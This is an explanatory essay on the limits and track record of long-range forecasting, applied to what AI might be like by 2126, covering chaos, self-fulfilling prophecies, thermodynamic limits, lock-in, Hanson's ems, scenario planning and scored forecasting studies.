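Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every five years. After a century it has doubled 20 times and is about a million times as large. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast's useful range by only about fifty years, because the error grows a thousandfold in ten doublings. Nobody knows the doubling time for errors in forecasts about society, or whether it is constant.

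Demand for video games may have changed the course of AI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the current boom in neural networks, on two gaming graphics cards. Without decades of demand from gamers, researchers might not have had cheap chips that suited neural networks, and a different approach to AI might have attracted the funding. To predict this influence in 1980, a forecaster would have had to see that arcade games mattered to the future of AI.

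But not all small differences compound. Lorenz's discovery rules out forecasting the weather on a particular day next July, but July will still be warmer than January in London. Similarly, someone else would probably have found a use for parallel chips, even if it took ten years longer, and a delay like that matters less over a century than over twenty years. So we may be able to forecast whether computation will be cheaper in 2126 than it is now, but not which company or country will lead in AI.

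### Forecasts that change what people do

People respond to forecasts about themselves, unlike comets. McDonough points out that Marx's warnings about capitalism gave capitalists information they could use to prevent a revolution. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite effect with Moore's law. It began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and chip companies then adopted it as a shared timetable. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind.

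Forecasts of AGI could hasten or delay its arrival. Predictions of an early date attract investors and talent, which could bring the date forward, but they also cause alarm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to coordinate the speed of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. A researcher who left Anthropic that month warned that AI could kill everyone. If such warnings slow development, AGI will arrive later than forecast, partly because people believed the forecasts.

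A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to her forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI disaster has a 30% chance if nobody expects one, and that each percentage point in her published forecast leads people to take precautions that reduce the risk by half a point. If she publishes 30%, the risk falls to 15%, so her forecast is too high. If she publishes 15%, the risk is 22.5%, so her forecast is too low. If she publishes 20%, the risk is 20%, and her forecast is correct. Herbert Simon, who helped make the chess forecast, showed in 1954 that some forecast will remain correct after people react to it, as long as their reactions change smoothly with the published number.

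To account for the effect of a forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react to it. Pollsters can study how voters respond to polls, but no one can study how governments in 2070 will respond to their own advisers' forecasts.

### Words that change their meaning

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. A forecast from 1926 that "computers will be common in 2026" would have come true only because the word now refers to machines.

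Turing noticed this problem in 1950 and made the change of meaning part of his forecast. He predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Whether this came true is debatable, so even a forecast about words can be hard to settle.

The surveys' definition of full automation of labour has a similar problem, since it requires machines that can do every occupation. If this means the occupations of 2026, machines might meet the definition while millions of people work in jobs created since then. If it means the occupations of whatever year the machines arrive, each new human job adds to what they must be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI definition compares machines with professionals at the 90th percentile. By 2100 those professionals may do nearly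 everything with AI, which would make it unclear whether the comparison measures their ability or the AI's.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI research may be in what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners don't agree on the right questions or on what counts as evidence. If so, a future theory of intelligence might make "AGI" as unhelpful a term as "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released.

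Forecasters can avoid some of this by fixing a concrete test in advance, but the test may no longer seem relevant by the time a machine passes it. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was clear, but when Deep Blue won, few specialists still thought that a chess champion had to be intelligent in any broader sense.

### Physical limits

Some claims about AI in 2126 avoid many of these problems because they concern what is possible and give no date. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information has a minimum energy cost:

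E = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. No discovery about algorithms will change it, because it follows from the laws of thermodynamics.

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation has to erase between 100 and 1,000 bits, the chip uses roughly 240,000 to 2.4 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing them, so efficiency could double 18 to 21 times before reaching that limit. At one doubling every two years, chips would reach it around 2060. Extending this trend to 2126 is therefore almost certainly wrong, unless the technology changes in a way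 that avoids the limit. Running computers colder would lower the limit, but cooling them also takes energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a practical one at scale.

Landauer's limit leaves a lot of room for computers to become more efficient. The middle of Cotra's anchors for training compute was about 10^35 FLOP. A one-gigawatt data centre with the H100's efficiency would need more than two million years to do that much computation. At the limit, assuming each operation erases 100 bits, it would need about eleven months. Energy alone therefore doesn't make such a training run impossible, even if algorithms never improve. But engineers may never come near the limit, and that much computation may not produce AGI. The limit also doesn't cap total computation, since people can build more power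 stations.

### The brain as proof

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased, that would allow about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, an upper limit on the brain's computation if it works by ordinary operations that erase information. The true figure is probably far lower. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. As Sarma and colleagues note, such estimates differ by orders of magnitude depending on what people choose to measure.

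The human brain is a physical object that has general intelligence and uses less power than many light bulbs, so the laws of physics permit such an object. Evolution produced the brain by selecting among random variations, so such an object can also arise without a designer.

The human brain doesn't prove that a digital computer can be intelligent. That conclusion also requires assuming that the brain's intelligence comes from information processing that a computer can reproduce. Most AI researchers accept this assumption, but the physicist Roger Penrose, for one, rejects it. The brain also doesn't prove that machines can greatly exceed human ability, although it would be surprising if evolution had reached the maximum possible intelligence, since a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal.

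The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not when people will build it. Birds have always shown people that heavier-than-air objects can fly, but people built a working aeroplane only in 1903. Living cells prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves, yet no one has made a living cell entirely from non-living ingredients. For a forecast of 2126, the brain is a good reason to put little probability on AGI being impossible, and Davidson's 10% already seems generous. But the brain is no reason to move probability from the 2120s to the 2040s.

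### Lock-in

If AI made some institution or set of values permanent, the world would then be easier to predict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make such permanence technologically feasible. In their view, AGI-based institutions could competently pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and successors reinterpret what they wrote. An AI system that understood the founders' aims could answer new questions as they would have, and engineers could copy it exactly. Suppose three copies compare their memories regularly, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any one copy. The chance that a given bit is wrong in at least two copies, so that a majority vote fails, is about three in a trillion. More copies would make it smaller.

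A regime that preserves its aims still needs someone to carry them out. Today a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may change sides. If AI systems did their work, the regime wouldn't need human loyalty. The regime would also have to be able to defeat every rival and survive natural disasters. The argument therefore requires that AGI arrives, that its makers can reliably give it the goals they intend, and that one institution, or a stable alliance, comes to dominate the world.

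Before *AGI and lock-in* appeared, Karnofsky had called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it lacked an in-depth technical report. *AGI and lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it argues mainly that lock-in is feasible. Feasibility doesn't imply that anyone will want lock-in, or that those who want it will gain control.

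Exact copying also protects only against random errors. Every copy of KataGo misjudged the same ring of stones, so a vote among thousands of copies would have confirmed the mistake. An opponent who found such a flaw in a ruling AI system could exploit it everywhere at once. Popper's argument applies here, because the system's designers couldn't know which later discoveries its enemies could use. One possible reply is that a dominant AI system would control most research and probably make the important discoveries first.

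An arrangement locked in by 2060 would need to last only 66 years, not a million, to still hold in 2126. The United States constitution has already lasted more than three times that long without AI. But a forecaster in 2026 would still have to predict which values or institution would win, and lock-in doesn't make that easier until it has happened.

### *The Age of Em* and the cost of detail

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is probably the most detailed conditional forecast of a world with human-level AI. Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain finely enough to run a working copy on a computer. He calls the copy an "em", short for emulation, and uses standard economics and social science to work out what would follow.

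Since companies could copy the best workers cheaply, em wages would fall close to the cost of running the hardware. Most ems would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They would live in a few dense cities, often think about a thousand times faster than humans, and work most of the time. Humans would live on their investments, if they had any. The economy might double every month, and the era might last only a year or two in calendar time.

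Each conclusion may be reasonable given the previous ones, but the probability of the whole story falls with every step. If a forecast has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, all five are right with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

With ten steps, the chance is 11%. Even ten steps at 95% each leave only 60%.

Readers often find a story more believable as it gains detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension has to happen in either case.

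Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also produce a figure that is too low. Yudkowsky has warned that people who divide an event into many stages tend to underestimate the probability of each one, because they forget how much success in the earlier stages should raise their confidence in the later ones. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Hanson's forecast of low wages, for example, could come true even if nobody ever builds an em. Scientists mapped the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain only in 2024, and it has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. Language models have meanwhile advanced without any brain scans, so ems now seem unlikely to be the first human-level AI. But any worker that companies can copy cheaply would put the same pressure on wages. Hanson's predictions about a few hundred original humans, however, do require ems.

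### What scenario analysis offers

Planners can write several contrasting stories and ask what they should do now to prepare for each, instead of estimating the probability of one detailed story. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the scenario is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for at short notice.

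A planner picks the uncertainties that matter most, such as when AGI arrives, and uses them to build a few possible futures. She then judges how well each possible decision would work in every future. The table shows invented scores, from 0 to 10, for three policies a government might adopt today.

| Policy | AGI by 2035 | AGI around 2080 | No AGI by 2126 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules for AGI | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
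| Wait for more evidence | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Train inspectors and build testing laboratories | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The third policy's worst score is better than the worst scores of the other policies, so a cautious government could choose it without deciding when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues favour such investments, including technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They also want planners to choose warning signs in advance. For example, if AI systems began to complete weeks-long software projects without help, planners who had assumed a late date would have to reconsider.

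Probabilities still matter, though. A government that is 90% sure of AGI by 2035, and splits the rest equally between the other two futures, would expect an average score of 8.3 from emergency rules and 6.9 from inspectors. Planners also use rough probabilities to decide which futures to put in the table. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a serious enough catastrophe. A future that nobody thought of won't appear in the table, which is a serious risk over a hundred years. Policies that keep options open, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, give later governments a chance to correct the omission.

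## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Some long-range forecasts may be accurate enough to use, even if nobody can foresee the details of the next century. The most direct evidence of this is the record of past forecasts. Alan Turing made two forecasts about the same test of machine intelligence, and researchers can already check one of them.

In Turing's test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. In a BBC radio discussion of the test, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), the mathematician Max Newman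 asked about a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, therefore calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute tests on two separate groups of participants. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, about as often as they picked the real people. Turing's fifty-year forecast required interrogators to be wrong at least 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen describe their results as the first evidence that any system passes a standard three-party test. Turing was therefore up to 25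 years too optimistic, though the error could be smaller because an earlier program that nobody tested properly might have reached 30%.

The size of Turing's error depends heavily on the pass rate he chose. In the same experiments, ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, passed as human 23% of the time. If he had chosen 20%, ELIZA might have met it within two decades of his paper. No program reached 50% until language models did.

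Turing also wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than about a billion bits of memory. The version of LLaMa-3.1 in the experiments has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times that much memory, although a smaller model might perform as well.

Turing's hundred-year forecast runs until 2052. The 2025 result doesn't refute it, because five minutes with an ordinary participant is much easier for a machine than the unrestricted questioning that Newman had in mind. If a machine survives such questioning before 2052, Turing was too cautious. Otherwise he was right, even if it takes much longer, because he said "at least" a hundred years.

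### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 placed it between 15 and 25 years ahead. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as newer ones, which suggests that many people were choosing a comfortable distance instead of calculating a date. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

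Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and amateurs predicted indistinguishable dates for human-level AI, and many writers have repeated this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Their data also can't show which group is more accurate, because every predicted date that had passed by 2012 was wrong and the rest were still in the future.

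A forecaster can reasonably keep saying that AI is twenty years away. If they believe it has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, their median forecast should stay at twenty years until it arrives. But if that rate had been correct since 1956, there would be only about a 9% chance that AI still hadn't arrived by 2026. The long wait is therefore some evidence that the people who kept saying "twenty years" were too optimistic.

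The database also consists of public statements, and someone who expects AI in two hundred years has little reason to write an article about it. Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking people who would otherwise have said nothing. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the time until machines can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, so they were not repeating a fixed number. Still, 18 years is within the range that earlier predictors favoured, and their dates passed without human-level AI.

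### Why success rates range from 14% to 89%

There are more forecasts of ordinary technologies to check, but researchers who score them get very different results. Fye and three co-authors (2013) found that about 38% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise that study in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, but obtained 76% for forecasts that looked even further ahead.

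Kott and Perconti, both at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, searched writing from the 1990s for descriptions of military technology in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior army scientists rated the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in use, even experimentally. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave special weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

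In a 2002 study, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967. The five-point scale ran from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and pervasive business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

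Kott and Perconti also cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters said that nine developments would occur by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and co-authors | 1 to 10 | Event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
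| Fye and co-authors | 11 or more | Event came close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list | 33 | Judges agreed on average that it had happened | 45% |
| Mental health care | 30 | Development occurred, or failed to, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Still a promising field of active research | 89% |

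Much of the conflict comes from the different definitions of success in the table. Fye and co-authors counted a forecast as correct only if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Suppose five technologies were forecast in 2000 for 2020, and they arrive in 2008, 2013, 2019, 2024 and 2040. Only the 2019 and 2024 arrivals fall inside the window, so the success rate is 40%. If each technology only has to exist by 2020, the rate is 60%. If it only has to be a promising field in 2020, the rate could be 100%.

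Accuracy fell from 38% to 14% even though the 30% rule gives distant forecasts a wider window. But Fye and co-authors excluded forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% doesn't measure accuracy at the distances that Kott and Perconti studied, let alone a century ahead.

Kott and Perconti's figure probably overstates how accurate the forecasts were. They discarded statements too vague to judge, and the people who made those might have been wrong more often. They also removed the original qualifications, so "it is possible, if research goes well" became "it will be available". They had no baseline, such as a survey of what ordinary officers expected in 1995, and they didn't count technologies that nobody predicted. Some forecasts may also have been self-fulfilling, since armies pay for the weapons they expect to need. But Kott and Perconti published two years before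 the deadline, so a few forecasts they counted as failures might still have come true in time.

In both the military forecasts and the 1967 list, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than the rest. The average score was 0.87 for military technologies that handle information, such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Albright's judges considered about 80% of the 1967 forecasts for computers and communications correct, and fewer than half of those in other fields. He suggested that forecasters did better on computing because it was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so they could extend the trend.

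### Scoring probabilities

A success rate ignores how sure the forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%. The Brier score takes this into account:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

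Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95% of the innovations on their list to come true, though their wording is ambiguous. Muehlhauser reads it this way partly because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than if they had given each one a 50% chance.

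The Brier score combines two skills. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The second is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster says "30%" every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21, and to lower it she would have to give higher probabilities on the days when it rains.

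### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The best evidence on long-range probabilities comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether certain countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Four members of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. Most of the others were highly educated generalists.

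Tetlock and colleagues chose events that are uncommon but do happen. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006, so 12% of the 25-year questions on proliferation came true, as did 23% of those on borders. Answering "no change" every time would therefore have produced a good score, and a fair test has to compare forecasters with that rule. The table gives average Brier scores for all three periods together.

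| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Always answering "no change" | Always giving the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat both rules, although the last column uses a base rate that nobody could have known in advance. On proliferation, the experts were clearly better than the non-experts. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, and nearly all of the experts' advantage came from distinguishing countries that would get the bomb from those that wouldn't. On 25-year questions, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to get it and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One person predicted in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years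 away. North Korea's first test came nine years later.

On borders, expertise didn't help, and the small difference in the table could be due to chance. Error also grew faster on borders, by 0.005 points for each additional year compared with 0.002 on proliferation. At 25 years, the experts' score was 0.05 on proliferation and 0.15 on borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the better explanation is that scientists know precisely what it takes to build a bomb, but nobody has equally clear principles for predicting when a country will break up.

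They extended these curves beyond the data and projected that, just after the fifty-year mark, forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who answered 50% to every question, while proliferation experts would still do better than that after a century. This is a bold extrapolation from 25 years. Events that are rare over 25 years also become common over a century. If the base rates stayed constant, 12% in 25 years would become 40% in a hundred, and 23% would become 65%, so "no change" would be a poor answer to both questions.

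Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and it helped most at 25 years. The average of the whole group beat most of its members.

### Nuclear war by 2097

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The answers for 100 years, a period that ends in 2097, are among the few numerical forecasts that look a century ahead. The table gives the average answers and the constant yearly chance each implies under the compounding formula. The yearly chances are approximate because averages of different people's answers don't compound exactly.

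| By | Experts' average | Implied yearly chance | Non-experts' average | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 2047 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 2097 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The proliferation experts' estimates were close to a constant nuclear war risk of half a per cent a year. The non-experts' estimates were much higher for short periods and rose too little over longer ones to fit a constant risk. The two groups' hundred-year estimates agreed, so knowing which group was more accurate up to 2022 doesn't help in choosing between their forecasts for 2097. Someone who held the experts' views in 1997 and then saw 25 years without nuclear war should now put the chance of one in the remaining 75 years at about 33%.

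Because no one used a nuclear weapon before 2022, the experts, who had thought it less likely, got better scores. But they may have been lucky. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale about rare catastrophes, and recommend a different scoring rule for them that penalises a forecaster much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

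Distant forecasts also reflected people's general outlook more than near ones did. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and this correlation rose from 0.55 for forecasts ten years ahead to 0.77 for forecasts a hundred years ahead. Forecasters with few facts about 2097 have to rely on their views of how the world works, and so do those forecasting AI in 2126.

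Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The groups were small, and people classified themselves as experts. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The researchers asked about slow-changing matters to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm. The results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but not how accurate such forecasts typically are.

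### Why the record is hard to learn from

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for better evidence but found little. He concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts.

His main complaint is that people worded the forecasts too loosely. Someone predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a judge could count that as success or dismiss it because the machine could only play chess. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources didn't give figures for exactly that year, and it isn't obvious where a city ends.

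Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few researchers recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary person would have predicted, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. Since hardly anyone planned to check the answers, forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

Marking forecasts as true or false can also hide how close they were. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, only 3% above the actual figure of about 6.15 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so this forecast was also about 3% too high, but it overestimated the increase since 1972 by roughly a quarter.

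Muehlhauser doubts that even good studies apply directly to his own work, which involves judging what grants will achieve. Most questions in Tetlock's later tournaments, which identified the superforecasters, had answers within six months. Superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before, while ordinary forecasters did little better than chance a year ahead. Muehlhauser finds this compatible with superforecasters' skill fading slowly, but the comparison extends only a year ahead, far short of a century.

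Holden Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's colleague at Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He thought critics relied on a few embarrassing examples. He commissioned Arb Research to collect and grade the predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made about the real future. In his judgment, Asimov did impressively and Heinlein badly, with Clarke in between. He concluded only that the record doesn't show long-range forecasting to be hopeless.

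The grades have most of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. The writers gave no probabilities, and the graders already knew the outcomes when they decided what each prediction meant and how difficult it had been. The choice of writers may also have raised the grades, since people still read Asimov partly because some of his predictions were accurate. Newspapers celebrated his 1964 description of the world of 2014, but Kott and Perconti know of no attempt to score it systematically. In the same year as this grading, the blogger Dan Luu graded a different set of futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most of them were usually wrong. Karnofsky may still be right that famous blunders prove little. But relying on a forecast for 2126 requires evidence that such forecasts succeed, and the mixed results of three novelists provide very little.

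### Where AI falls

Forecasters have done best when they could extend a steady trend, as they can for some questions about AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts of computing prices and spending held up well over five years, much as the 1967 forecasts for computers did over 33 years. But the success of the 1967 forecasts doesn't extend to everything computers do. A forecaster in 1967 could expect businesses to use more computers without knowing what anyone would invent, but to predict machine intelligence, they had to guess how much computation it would take and which methods would work.

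Nuclear proliferation offers a closer comparison. Only a few governments can build a bomb, and their programmes are difficult to hide. Similarly, only a few companies have the money to train the largest AI models, and outsiders can identify the data centres they use. An expert who follows these companies closely might well beat a generalist at forecasting over ten or twenty years. But no one knows how much computation AGI needs in the way that physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. In that respect, AGI is more like the break-up of a country, where experts can describe the pressures but have no threshold to watch. Forecasters of AGI also have to borrow a base rate from other inventions, whereas Tetlock's forecasters could use the records of several countries that had built nuclear weapons and many borders that had moved.

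Errors in timing matter less in a century forecast if the question is only whether something will exist by a deadline. Kott and Perconti's 76% success rate comes from questions of this type. Timing errors matter more in forecasts of what AI will do to jobs or governments, because those effects may not last until the deadline.

Overconfidence would worsen Brier scores even on a deadline question. In the 2023 survey, many of the probabilities AI researchers gave for automating all work by 2100 were close to 0% or 100%. If half of a group answers 0% and the other half answers 100%, their average Brier score will be 0.5 whatever happens. If they all answer 50%, it will be 0.25. Some of the confident researchers may have good reasons for their views, but there is no record of accurate forecasts that far ahead to support them.

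## How to test a century forecast before it falls due

Nobody who forecasts today what AI will be like in 2126 will live to see the forecast scored. A prize for accuracy would add little incentive, because the winner's descendants would collect it and, at 5% interest, $1,000 paid in 2126 is worth less than $8 today.

Researchers have tried to get some of the benefits of scoring a forecast before it falls due. They have tested forecasters on questions with nearer dates, looked for early events that opposing camps predict differently, rewarded people for predicting each other's answers, and asked experts the same questions again years later.

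### Near-term questions as a test

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether the people who forecast best over three years also share a view of 2100. If they did, readers would have some reason to adopt that view. According to the institute, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, split roughly equally between superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the period to 2100, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally in mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other.

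The tournament's experts and superforecasters mostly failed to persuade each other, and they disagreed most about AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the main report on the tournament, defines extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument hardly narrowed these gaps.

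By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
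| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But they overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't underestimating technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were closer on AI and further off on these two climate questions, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

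Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

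Judgement about 2100 may still be related to skill, despite this result. Three years without a disaster are likely whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%, so forecasters who disagree that much get almost the same scores. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which is also why the simple rules did so well.

The four AI questions are more informative. On each one, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Because much the same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, it is more reasonable to count them as one surprise, at the average ratio, than to multiply the four ratios together. A reader who had trusted both groups equally might then favour the experts' view of AI by a little under 3 to 1, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying would give.

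Even then, the forecast for 2100 changes little. A reader who gave equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would start with a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI. Giving the experts three times as much weight as the superforecasters raises that to 2.3%. The calculation also assumes that people who were right about the speed of AI are more likely to be right about whether it will kill everyone, and the tournament found no evidence of that.

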